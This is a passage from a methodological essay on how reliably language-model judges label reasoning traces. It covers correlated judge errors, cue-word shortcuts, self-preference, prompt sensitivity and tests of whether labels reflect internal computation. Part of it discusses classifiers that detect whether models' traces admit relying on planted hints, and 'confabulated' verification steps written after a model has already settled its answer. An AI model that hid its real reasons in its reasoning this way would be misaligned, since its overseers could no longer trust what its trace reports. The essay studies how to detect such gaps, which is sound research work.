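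The gap also depends on the model that wrote the traces. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Subtracting the average gap of 12.9 points from the pipeline's results to estimate Sonnet's would give a figure about 18 points too high for Qwen3.5-27B and 22 points too low for OLMo-3.1-32B.

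### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Young attributes the disagreement to the classifiers measuring different things. The patterns detect whether a trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet assesses whether the answer relies on it. In one typical trace, which could defensibly be labeled either way, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis also arrives at B. The patterns count this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the professor's opinion as incidental.

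The sycophancy results fit this explanation well. A trace that presents a hint as its reason will nearly always mention the hint, so a stricter definition should remove yes labels and add almost none. The disagreements match this, with 883 yes labels removed and 2 added. The metadata results don't fit, because the supposedly stricter judge gives more yes labels than the pipeline.

The companion paper, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that the three models in the pipeline were asked, like Sonnet, whether the hint was "load-bearing" for the answer. The pipeline labels a trace no only if no pattern matches and at least two of those three models vote no. Sonnet labeled 722 (40%) of the 1,791 traces in this group yes. So in 722 of the 2,768 disagreements (26%), models with the same written definition reached opposite conclusions. Different definitions can explain at most the other 74%, and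 probably less, since a pattern can also match by accident and Sonnet can miss a real acknowledgment.

Some of the 722 may be due to missing text. The pipeline gave its models at most 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median trace length ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. Others depend on how a judge interprets a phrase. One model wrote that D "appears most consistent with the expected format", and Sonnet took this as a reference to the planted metadata, but the phrase could also refer to the format of the answer.

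Young's tables also leave it unclear how much the three models contributed to the pipeline's total. The patterns' yes rates average 74.4% when broken down by model but 81.9% when broken down by hint type. The three models added about eight points if the first average is right, and less than one if the second is.

Young had no human labels, so the counts can't show which classifier was wrong in any of these cases. A better design would ask every judge whether the trace mentions the hint and, separately, whether it gives the hint as a reason. Comparing each judge's two answers would then measure the effect of the definition. If judges still disagreed on the same question, the cause would be errors or ambiguous traces.

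### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Many studies validate a judge by comparing its labels with those of a second judge. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 label steps as reflection, backtracking or other. They used the labels to identify the directions in a small model's activations associated with each behavior. They then repeated the labeling with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list. GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94% of the steps, and every pair of methods agreed on more than 85%. Zhang and colleagues took this agreement as validation of the labels.

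But one of those methods was the keyword list, which labels a step as reflection if it contains a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me check", and as backtracking if it contains one like "Alternatively" or "another approach". If two frontier models agree with this list on more than 85% of steps, either the task is easy or the models are also relying on keywords. The second explanation is plausible because the prompt included only one step, without the preceding text. A judge can't tell from "Wait, the slope should be negative" alone whether the model is about to change its approach.

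The figures also measure raw agreement, which is high whenever both judges label most steps "other". If each judge labeled 80% of steps "other", 15% "reflection" and 5% "backtracking", they would agree on 66.5% of steps by chance. Agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of 0.82, and 85% would give 0.55.

Even a high kappa between judges wouldn't settle the matter, because judges can share mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right about 92% of yes-or-no labels:

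| | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the judges agree | 85% | 94% |
| Steps on which both are wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The judges in the right-hand column agree more often, and their agreed labels are wrong more than six times as often.

The correlation of 0.56 is a real measurement, though from another task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth is

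$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula has the same form as the design effect for steps from one trace. The three frontier models were worth 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each) had a correlation of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5.

Using judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Frontier models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 for pairs of one frontier and one small model. But a majority vote of six frontier and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier models by themselves, which reached 93.3%.

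No such correlation is available for labels on reasoning steps, although the ThinkARM team could calculate one because its judges labeled the same sentences, which humans had also labeled. Evidence from other grading tasks is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' findings. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges that graded answers to riddles shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The cause could be shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric or conventions that the human raters never wrote down, but the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

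Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because either at least one judge is wrong or the category is unclear. In the riddle study, people disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that the judges disagreed on, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers. Steps that two judges label differently are therefore a good place to look for gaps in a codebook.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchTrace* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often disagreed when annotating failures in 1,821 episodes of agents playing text games, shopping and planning trips. The episodes record actions and results rather than reasoning, but annotating them is similar to labeling reasoning steps. Each judge marked where a failure occurred and chose its type. Their agreement on the type, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks.

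Those kappas probably overstate agreement, because they cover only failures that both judges considered central and placed in largely the same steps. Both judges also started from the same draft, written by a rule-based program. Huang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the two lowest values to more complex lists of failure types, but those lists had six and nine types, and a task with 15 types had a higher kappa of 0.525. Overlap between types is a more likely cause. In the text games, "loop" means repeating the same action in the same room without progress, and "feedback blindness" means repeating an action after the game has rejected it, so an agent that tries a locked door five times fits both labels.

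A human expert resolved the conflicts between the two judges. Checking only conflicts saves time but misses cases where both judges gave the same wrong label, so the expert should also check a random sample of cases where the judges agreed.

### Cue words

Judges make some of the same mistakes partly because they use the same shortcuts, such as labeling a step by a word that often accompanies a behavior. "Wait" often comes before a real change of course, so a judge that relies on the word can do fairly well, but it will be wrong whenever a model writes "Wait" and continues with the same approach.

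*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and let the model continue. The judge labeled revisions more often after "Wait," than after "Next," at every stage of training, by 6.7 percentage points in the base model and 15.3 at the end. A program that looked for changed values found no such effect, which suggests that the word itself affected the judge's labels. But the program was unreliable, since another language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program had flagged. "Wait," may also have led the model to revise more, because the model wrote new text after each insertion.

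A cleaner test changes only the word. The researcher deletes "Wait," from a hundred steps that the judge labeled backtracking, adds it to a hundred that the judge labeled something else, and has the judge label all of them again. The share of labels that flip measures how much the judge relies on the word. Some flips are legitimate if the codebook has a category for interjections, such as Li and colleagues' "monitor".

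Some studies build a reliance on cue words into their method. Roytburg and colleagues' backtracking prompt lists "But", "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" among the indicators to look for. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million traces for shifts in reasoning. A program first checked each trace for a cue such as "wait" or "recheck". Traces without a cue were counted as having no shift and never reached the judge, GPT-4o, so the study would miss any change of method that a model didn't announce. They found shifts in about 6.3% of traces and describe their estimates as conservative. GPT-4o's instructions also included the sentence "Be conservative; these events are rare", which pushes the labels towards one of the study's main findings, that shifts are rare.

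The prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), by contrast, lists cue words but gives priority to the rules about what the step achieved. That is sensible, but the deletion test is still needed to find out whether a judge follows the instruction. Studies that count keywords can at least check how much their results depend on a single word. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), "wait" made up 87% of the matches for reversals, so every rate was also calculated without it.

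The problem also occurs outside reasoning traces. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, by Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, cites earlier work on classroom transcripts in which models labeled any teacher's question that began with "Why" as a request for reasoning.

### Text from the judge's own family

Language models tend to favor text from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges ranked the same answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges preferred their own answers. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed almost no preference, possibly because its preference varies by subject.

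One suggested mechanism is that a judge favors text it would have been likely to write, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) set out to test. Another is that judges make the same errors as the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right if they would have given the same one. The effect was sometimes large for models from the same provider as the judge.

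All of this evidence comes from judges of quality or correctness, so it doesn't show whether a judge also finds more checking or planning in its own family's traces. It might, for instance, be more willing to label a familiar "Let me make sure" as checking. Shared errors more directly threaten any category that depends on correctness, such as "catches a mistake", because a judge that makes the same mistake won't detect it.

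The model's name must be removed from the prompt, but this is not enough because the style of the trace can still reveal the model. Testing whether judges have a preference for their own family requires judges from at least two of the families under study. Suppose a Qwen judge labels 30% of Qwen's steps and 22% of Llama's steps as checking, while a Llama judge labels 26% and 24%. The Qwen judge is 4 points above the Llama judge on Qwen's traces and 2 points below it on Llama's. The difference between these gaps, 6 points, is the own-family effect. A judge that applied the label more often regardless of family would be higher by a similar amount on both sets of traces.

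### Wording and order of the categories

When a step fits two categories, small details of the prompt can determine which one the judge chooses. To measure this on reasoning traces, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave GPT-4o differently worded versions of their prompt. Its labels agreed across the versions at a kappa of about 0.73, lower than the 0.79 they report between GPT-4o and the majority of their human labelers. They combined several versions of the prompt, perhaps because combined labels are usually steadier than those from any one version.

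Small changes also add up over many decisions. When the medical judges ranked the same sets of eight answers with and without a list of criteria, the two rankings agreed on the better of any two answers 91.5% of the time but matched in full only 16.1% of the time. A study that reports a ranking of 12 models or a sequence of 200 labels is vulnerable to the same problem. An earlier study that Ahtisham and colleagues cite found that precision in deductive coding, where a model applies ready-made categories to text, ranged from 0.10 to 0.87 depending on the prompt and the category.

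Evidence that order affects labels comes from judges that compare answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a preference for answers in a certain position as one of the biases. Choosing between answers differs from choosing between categories, so this is only a reason to test whether the order of categories in a codebook matters. Running the judge with the categories in several random orders is enough. If the judge labels more steps "verify" whenever that category comes first, the share of "verify" steps partly reflects the layout of the prompt.

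Default rules for uncertain cases also affect the results. The prompt from Zhang and colleagues has the judge label every doubtful step "others", and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro count every uncertain verdict as no shift. Both rules lower the counts of rarer behaviors, especially for models whose traces are harder to read.

### Knowing whether the answer was right

Evidence that a trace ended in a wrong answer may lead a judge to label steps as doubt or failed attempts when it otherwise would not. If the answer was right, the judge may rate the steps too favorably. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes the second case, again in the rating of answers, as "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores logical errors in the steps and considers only the final result. Huang, Pang and colleagues had the same concern about human labelers, so they hid from them which code was correct.

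The bias matters most when a study relates behavior to success. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces with a shift tended to be less accurate. Their main text describes a rubric under which GPT-4o scored each trace for correctness, for a shift and for whether the shift helped. Scoring a trace as wrong first might have made GPT-4o more likely to label a shift, which would create part of the reported relationship. The system prompt they print covers only the shift, which is safer, but a judge that can solve the problem may still detect that the answer is wrong.

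A researcher can measure the effect by having the judge label the same traces three times, once with a note that the answer was right, once with a note that it was wrong and once with no note. The text doesn't change, so any systematic difference in the labels is bias.

Some codebooks require the judge to know the outcome. *Self-Verification Dilemma*, for example, distinguishes a check that repairs a real error from one that confirms a correct result, so its judge has to know which results were correct. When a problem's intermediate values are known, it is better to have the judge label only the check and use a program to compare the values before and after it.

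### Long inputs

A judge that labels 300 steps in one call may apply the codebook less carefully towards the end, skip steps or start repeating its recent labels. There is little direct evidence of such drift in step labels. The usual precaution is to cut traces short, which discards every step past the cutoff. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro kept the first 4,096 characters of reasoning, which probably did little harm in math, where they limited the model to 750 tokens. Young used almost the same limit for the pipeline's models, but it left out about three-quarters of a typical trace from the model with the longest traces.

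Drift in the judge's labels is easy to confuse with a real change in behavior, because models tend to check their work late in a trace. To tell them apart, a researcher can pick short passages from early and late in the traces and have the judge label each one twice, once in the call for the full trace and once in a fresh call with only the preceding 20 steps as context. The fresh call lacks some context, so the labels will differ a little everywhere. If they differ more for late passages than for early ones, the judge is probably drifting.

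### Repeat runs and changing models

A judge's labels can also change between runs when the judge, the prompt and the steps stay the same. Researchers usually set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. Hosted models can still give different labels on different runs, partly because the way the provider groups requests causes tiny rounding differences. Researchers can measure this noise with two or three repeat runs on a few hundred steps. The repeat runs also give a baseline for the other tests. For example, a kappa of 0.73 between two wordings of a prompt is weak evidence that the wording matters if two runs of the same wording reach only 0.75, but strong evidence if they reach 0.98.

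Updates are harder to detect. A provider can change a model without changing its name, or serve it with different numerical precision or a different hidden system prompt. This also affects the models being studied. Sonnet labeled 74.8% of DeepSeek-R1's traces as acknowledging the hint, whereas a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for that model. Young gives three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a broader criterion and an update to the hosted R1. There is no way to tell how much each contributed to the 36-point difference.

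Researchers shouldn't assume that the error rates they measured for one version of a judge apply to a newer version. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed, and the judges' errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. These were small models on a preference task, but versions of a commercial model usually differ by far more than the random seed.

A study should therefore record the dated version of the judge, the provider, the settings and the dates of the runs. Young gives Sonnet's dated version but names both Anthropic and the reseller OpenRouter as providers. The judge should label all traces in a comparison during the same period and in random order. If it labels one model's traces in March and another's in June, an update to the judge in May will look like a difference between the models. Labeling the same hundred control traces at the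 start and the end would reveal such an update.

Providers eventually withdraw their models, and after that nobody can repeat the labeling. Open-weight judges such as Llama 3.3 70B avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. With other judges, researchers have to publish the prompts and the labels, as Young did with the labels for every trace and classifier. Anyone who continues the work with a new judge can then relabel part of the old data and see how much the new labels differ from the old ones. Human labels on that part would also show which set is closer to the codebook.

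### A sensitivity test

A researcher can combine these checks in one test, using a few hundred traces from each model under study. The researcher chooses three judges and three wordings of the prompt before seeing any results. The judges should come from different families, and one should be clearly weaker or older than the others, since they are less likely to share its errors. The prompts should express the same definitions in different words and list the categories in different orders. The researcher removes model names and any formatting that could identify the model, shuffles the traces, and leaves out whether the answers were correct. A fixed rule divides the traces into steps, so that only the labels can vary.

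This gives nine sets of labels. The researcher then calculates the study's result from each set, because readers can't tell from an average kappa whether the finding holds. Suppose the claim is that model A backtracks more than model B. The invented figures below are the differences, in percentage points, between the two models' shares of backtracking steps.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
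|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Judge 2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Judge 3 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 |

A paper that used only the first judge would report a difference of about 4 points. The full range is −0.4 to 4.4 points, and most of that variation comes from the choice of judge. Eight of the nine results favor model A, but they aren't independent, because the same traces and the same three judges produced all of them. The next task would be to read the steps on which the first and third judges disagree. If those steps are rechecked calculations, the codebook needs a clearer rule about whether rechecking counts as backtracking.

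Young also recommends reporting a range, and gives 69.7 to 82.6% as an example. But that range reflects both the difference between two definitions and the errors made under each. It would be more useful to report one range for traces that mention the hint and another for traces that rely on it.

The test is cheap for short labels. Sonnet's yes-or-no verdicts on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99, so nine sets of such labels for 300 traces would cost about $13 at the same price. Step labels cost more because the judge writes many per trace. The resulting range leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of traces, so it is not a confidence interval. The true difference may also lie outside the range if all three judges make the same mistake, such as counting every "Wait" as backtracking.

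## Whether a label describes what the model is doing

Suppose every judge and every person in a study labels "Let me verify: 7 × 12 = 84" as verification. The label could stand for three different claims:

- Wording: the sentence reads like a check.
- Function: the step works as a check in the written argument. It tests an earlier statement, and the result affects what comes next.
- Computation: the model is checking internally. While it writes the sentence, the network compares the earlier value with a new one.

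One claim can hold without the others. If the number 84 is new at this point, the sentence is a first calculation worded like a check. If the trace had already stated that 7 × 12 is 84, the step works as a check for anyone following the argument, but the network may have copied the number from the earlier line without checking it.

Agreement between human labelers supports the claim about wording. It supports the claim about function only if the codebook defines the category by function and the labelers saw enough of the trace to apply that definition. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, for example, had annotators link each check to the step it tests. Human agreement never supports the claim about computation, because labelers see only the text and would agree just as well if the network had copied the 84.

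Reasoning traces as a whole still help models answer correctly. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li, Yang and colleagues found that models answered 27.0% of questions correctly without a trace and 68.6% with one. This doesn't show which sentences help, or whether a sentence labeled as verification helps by verifying anything.

### Kinds of validity

Social scientists distinguish several kinds of validity, and each suggests a different test of a label.

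| Kind | Question | A test for "verification" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the definition cover the whole category and nothing else? | Ask experts whether it includes rough estimates and second methods, and excludes plain repetition |
| Convergent | Does the label agree with a different kind of measurement? | Have a program find the steps that recompute an earlier value |
| Discriminant | Could the label be tracking something else? | Compare steps with similar words or a similar position in the trace |
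| Predictive | Does the label forecast what it should? | See whether wrong values get corrected more often after a labeled check |

A second language-model judge adds little convergent evidence because it reads the same text in a similar way. Each of these tests supports a claim about the model's computation only if it measures or changes something inside the model, or changes the trace and measures how the model responds.

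Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that labels for a reasoning model's remarks on its own steps help predict whether those steps are correct. Their scheme links remarks such as "Looks good" or "but I am not sure" to the steps they evaluate. On math and science questions, 78.1% of steps with positive remarks were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain remarks and 45.6% for negative ones. Gemini 3 Flash rated the correctness of each step from the earlier steps it depends on, so the later remark couldn't influence the rating. But models may make more errors and express more doubt on hard steps, so this pattern could appear even if a model hadn't detected any particular error.

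The results for explicit corrections are similar. When a trace contradicted one of its own recent steps, the replacement was correct in 84% of cases, but the original had been correct in 64%, so most of the steps that the models "corrected" were already right.

### What researchers claim for their categories

Some researchers hold that categories from human problem solving describe how models think. Li, Zhang and colleagues call R1's traces "well-aligned" with Schoenfeld's theory and argue that labeling the traces shows how the model regulates its own reasoning. In the labeled traces, planning often leads to implementing and reading often leads to analyzing, which the researchers see as a strong match with human behavior.

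This fit is good evidence about the text but weak evidence about the model's computation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including worked solutions, so their traces should resemble human solutions whatever happens inside the network. Almost any written solution states a plan before carrying it out. Annotators also had to give every sentence one of seven labels, so every sentence would have a label even if the categories fit poorly.

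Other researchers, including Jeong and colleagues, claim only to describe functions expressed in the text. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* likewise defines its categories by their observable role in the trace. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, the ThinkARM study, is somewhere in between, since it calls the same theory a "lens" but also describes the typical order of the labels as a "cognitive heartbeat".

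ThinkARM shows that each of its categories has its own vocabulary, such as "maybe" for exploring and "wrong" for verifying, and offers this as evidence that the categories capture more than superficial variation. This is a weak test because the guidebook lists typical phrases for the categories, and a judge that labeled by phrase alone would produce the same result.

A stronger argument for ThinkARM's labels is that they help predict whether an answer is right. ThinkARM fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five reasoning models, using the share of each label and the transitions between labels. Traces with a larger share of exploring were more often wrong (a coefficient of −0.54), while those that moved from exploring to monitoring were more often right (+0.41). A larger share of verifying went with right answers (+0.21), but verifying immediately after exploring went with wrong ones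 (−0.45). Labels can help predict correctness even if they describe only the text.

### Reading the labels from a model's activations

Jeong and colleagues tested whether a model's activations contain more information about a step's label than the step's words do. They trained probes to predict, from the activations of three models, GPT-5's labels for eight operations, such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. For comparison, they trained one classifier on only the words of each step and another on only its position in the trace.

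They scored all of these by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For deduction, for example, AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random span labeled "deduction" a higher deduction score than a random span with another label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The figures are averages over the eight operations.

| What the classifier sees | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
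|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Words in the span | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

For Qwen3-8B, the words-only classifier ranked 15.1% of such pairs wrongly, compared with 6.3% for the probe. The activations therefore contain information about the labels that a list of the span's words lacks. Further controls support this. The Qwen3-8B probe still reached an AUROC of 0.919 on spans with vocabulary typical of a different operation. Among spans from similar positions in the trace, AUROC never fell below 0.916.

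But the word classifier was a weak baseline. It only counted the words in the span, ignoring their order, whereas activations also reflect the preceding text. Jeong and colleagues showed that this context matters by stopping the first token of a span from attending to the previous 30 tokens, which lowered the probe's score for the correct operation. A fairer comparison would use a text classifier that is also given the preceding steps. If it matched the probe, the advantage of the activations would be that they summarize the context well.

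Jeong and colleagues also tried the method on a novel, *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which GPT-5 labeled with five functions such as question, response and speculation. Averaged over layers, AUROC was only 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations with the same number of examples. The method therefore doesn't find strong structure in every set of labels. In another control, which used traces with wrong final answers, the probe reached 0.955 on spans with factual errors and 0.971 on comparable spans without them. This is good evidence that the labels track the type of operation rather than whether the model performed it correctly.

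However, a probe that recovers labels cannot show that the labels are right, because it can also learn the judge's regular mistakes. There is even a sign that this happened. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 76.2% of the spans that people checked. Suppose the people were right about the rest and GPT-5's mistakes were spread at random over the other seven operations. A probe that gave a high score to every span of the true operation and a low score to all others would then have an AUROC of only

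$$\frac{1 + 0.762 - 0.034}{2} = 0.864$$

against GPT-5's labels. Here 0.762 is the share of spans with a given label that truly belong to that operation, and 0.034 is the corresponding share among spans with other labels. The Qwen3-8B probe did better, at 0.937. So either the people made many of the mistakes, or the probe learned some of GPT-5's habits, such as which operations it tends to confuse.

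A more informative test would use steps on which the judge and people disagree. If a probe trained on the judge's labels reproduces the judge's answers there, it has learned the judge's version of the category. A probe trained on human labels might predict human answers equally well, and comparing the two scores wouldn't show which version is right. None of this yet applies to verification, because Jeong and colleagues left behaviors like checking and backtracking out of their eight operations on the grounds that they may extend over several steps.

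### Links in the text and influence in the network

A step's function in an argument depends on how it connects to other steps, so one can ask whether the connections in the text match how one step influences another inside the model. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues tested this with traces that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote for competition math problems. For each pair of steps, they used a masking method from Bogdan and colleagues to block the model's attention to the earlier step, and measured how much its predictions for the words of the later step changed. They then checked whether the pairs with the largest changes were the ones their judge had linked in the text.

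The measured influence predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest steps before it, so most of the match came from how close the steps were to each other. For example, if a step verifies a value from forty steps earlier, the annotation links the two, but masking may show more influence from the sentence just before the check.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that causal dependencies in the model don't reflect the structure of the text. That may be right, but problems with the annotated links or with masking could produce the same result. Gemini annotated the links, and it was much less reliable at this than at labeling step types. If it missed distant links more often than close ones, choosing the nearest steps would look better than it should. Masking an essential step may change little if a later step repeats its value,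 because the model can read the value there instead.

Running the comparison on the 31 traces with human-made links would test the first explanation. Masking an earlier step along with every later repetition of its content could test the second.

### Checks after the answer is settled

A check has less effect if the model has already committed to its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues tried to measure when this happens in nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into word probabilities, as if the network ended there. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far.

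The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% across combinations of model and benchmark. The average is not corrected for chance, and two unrelated signals that are each positive on half the steps would match on 50%.

In the most common type of mismatch, the probability of the answer barely changed during the step. These "confabulated steps" made up 58.0% of the 168,302 detected mismatches. In one example, a distilled R1 model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path". That sentence reads like a check and may serve as one in the argument, but Li, Yang and colleagues interpret steps like this as continuation after the model has committed to an answer, with little bearing on that answer.

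The 58.0% is weaker evidence for this interpretation than it seems. The criterion requires the probability to change by less than 0.02, but not to be high. About 85% of these steps came from traces in which the model had not committed to an answer two or more steps before the text gave it. Some of the steps may be mismatches of the opposite kind, in which the text already contains the answer but the internal probability is low.

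The measure may also miss knowledge that the model already has. In a trace about the minimum value of an expression, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 while the probability of the answer was still 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 in the next step, where the model stated that 16 was the minimum. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens may detect commitment to the answer's wording rather than knowledge of the solution.

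To rule out genuine checking, the study examined 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces. The committed answer never changed during these steps, whereas real checks should sometimes lead to a revision. But this result follows largely from the definition of a confabulated step, because a step that overturned the answer would normally move the answer's probability by more than 0.02 and so be excluded. A real check that confirms a correct answer should also leave that answer unchanged.

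People and judges who read the trace can't easily detect any of this. Three language models classified 300 cases from the text and a summary of the internal signals. Their agreement was high by one measure (an AC1 of 0.78) and modest by another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.362). Their majority label matched the activation-based one in only 24% of cases. Part of the gap arises because the judges labeled whole traces while the activation-based method labeled steps, but agreement among the judges clearly didn't mean they agreed with the internal measure.

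### Behaviors and correct answers

Another way to test a label is to see whether the behavior goes with correct answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* did this for nine behaviors in 15,282 responses from 15 models, seven of which also take images. GPT-4o marked each behavior as present or absent in the whole response. The study defines the Behavioral Lift of a behavior *b* as

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ present}) - P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ absent})$$

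It found that the behaviors that reasoning models show much more often than ordinary models are not the ones with the highest Lift. The table's first two columns cover all the models, the third covers only the text models, and the last compares eight responses by one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to each of 250 math problems.

| Behavior | Share in reasoning models | Share in ordinary models | Lift (points) | Same-question difference (points) |
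|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | Similar | Similar | +79.6 | +30.5 |

The last column shows why a behavior with a low Lift can still be useful. Hard questions lead to more wrong answers and probably also to more doubt and self-correction. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The penalty for expressing uncertainty then disappears, and the advantage of self-correction doubles, though the samples also differ.

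Another problem is that the confidence calibration label may partly reflect whether the answer was correct. GPT-4o was supposed to mark calibration as present if the model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Responses with the label were correct 99.6% of the time, and those without it 20.0%. But GPT-4o also received the correct answer, and a judge that knows an answer is wrong can easily decide that a confident response was overconfident. Comparing responses to the same question doesn't remove this problem, because the judge still knows which of them are right.

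The study argues that the "calibrated" label reflects sound reasoning and not just a correct answer. GPT-4o gave this label to only 3.4% of text models' lucky guesses (right answers with faulty reasoning), compared with 95.9% of their responses with sound reasoning. However, GPT-4o assigned all of these labels and may have made them consistent with each other. Relabeling the responses with a judge that isn't shown the answers would show how much of the 79.6 points remains.

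The researchers also tested how two prompts affected Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a math benchmark. The first encouraged calibrated confidence, suitable domain knowledge and awareness of missing information, and it raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.6%. The second told the model to express doubt at every step, and it lowered accuracy to 80.2%. This is evidence that instructions about reasoning style affect accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. The first prompt raised the share of responses labeled as calibrated by only 3.4 points, while it lowered the share labeled as acknowledging uncertainty by 21.2 points. The second prompt made the model write doubts it might not otherwise have expressed, and these may affect accuracy differently from doubts that arise unprompted.

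### Changing a step to see what it does

To get evidence that a model is really checking, researchers have to change the trace or the activations and observe what the model does differently. The simplest interventions are removing a step, replacing its text, and having the model write it again.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested removal by cutting off 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. On competition math and graduate-level science questions, the difference from a nearby cut was close to zero. They picked the confabulated step with the highest answer probability in each trace, so accuracy should be higher than after a random cut even if later steps matter. Comparing accuracy with and without the cut would test more directly whether the later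 steps were necessary.

They also replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from another trace, leaving everything else in place. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a different step. This supports their view that the content of confabulated steps matters less. But the effect was small for any step, probably because the rest of the trace usually contains enough information to reach the answer.

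Removing or replacing a check can miss its effect. If the earlier value was right, a genuine check confirms it, and the answer is the same with or without the check. The researcher therefore has to introduce an error that the check could catch. One way is to make an earlier value wrong in half of the traces, then let the model continue either from "Let me verify:" or directly from the next part of the solution. The invented figures below are shares of correct final answers.

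| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier value right | 90% | 90% |
| Earlier value wrong | 60% | 35% |

From the first row alone, the check would appear to do nothing, but in the second row it rescues 25% of the traces with an error. A control should replace "Let me verify:" with a neutral opening such as "Let me write that down:", since any extra text might give the model another chance to detect the error.

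The same design can distinguish checking from copying. If the trace now states that 7 × 12 is 86, the researcher can let the model complete "Let me verify: 7 × 12 =". If it writes 86, it probably copied the earlier value. If it writes 84, it obtained the product in some other way, and if it then corrects the earlier line, it has used the discrepancy between the two values. But planted errors may be easier for the model to catch than its own, because a model that made a mistake once is likely to repeat it when checking.

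Asking a model to check its work has mixed effects. Li, Yang and colleagues appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and let the model write a correction. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 40% on 40 science questions, but fell from 87.5% to 65% on 40 logic problems. Guessing would score about 25% on the four-option science questions, well above the initial 0%, so part of the gain may have come from a second chance to give a readable answer.

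Having the model rewrite a step labeled as checking keeps the text natural, but the new version may contain the same check, or the model may make the check one step later. The measured effect on the answer is then small even if checking matters. A large effect shows that the step influenced the answer, but it may have done so by introducing a new method rather than by testing the old result.

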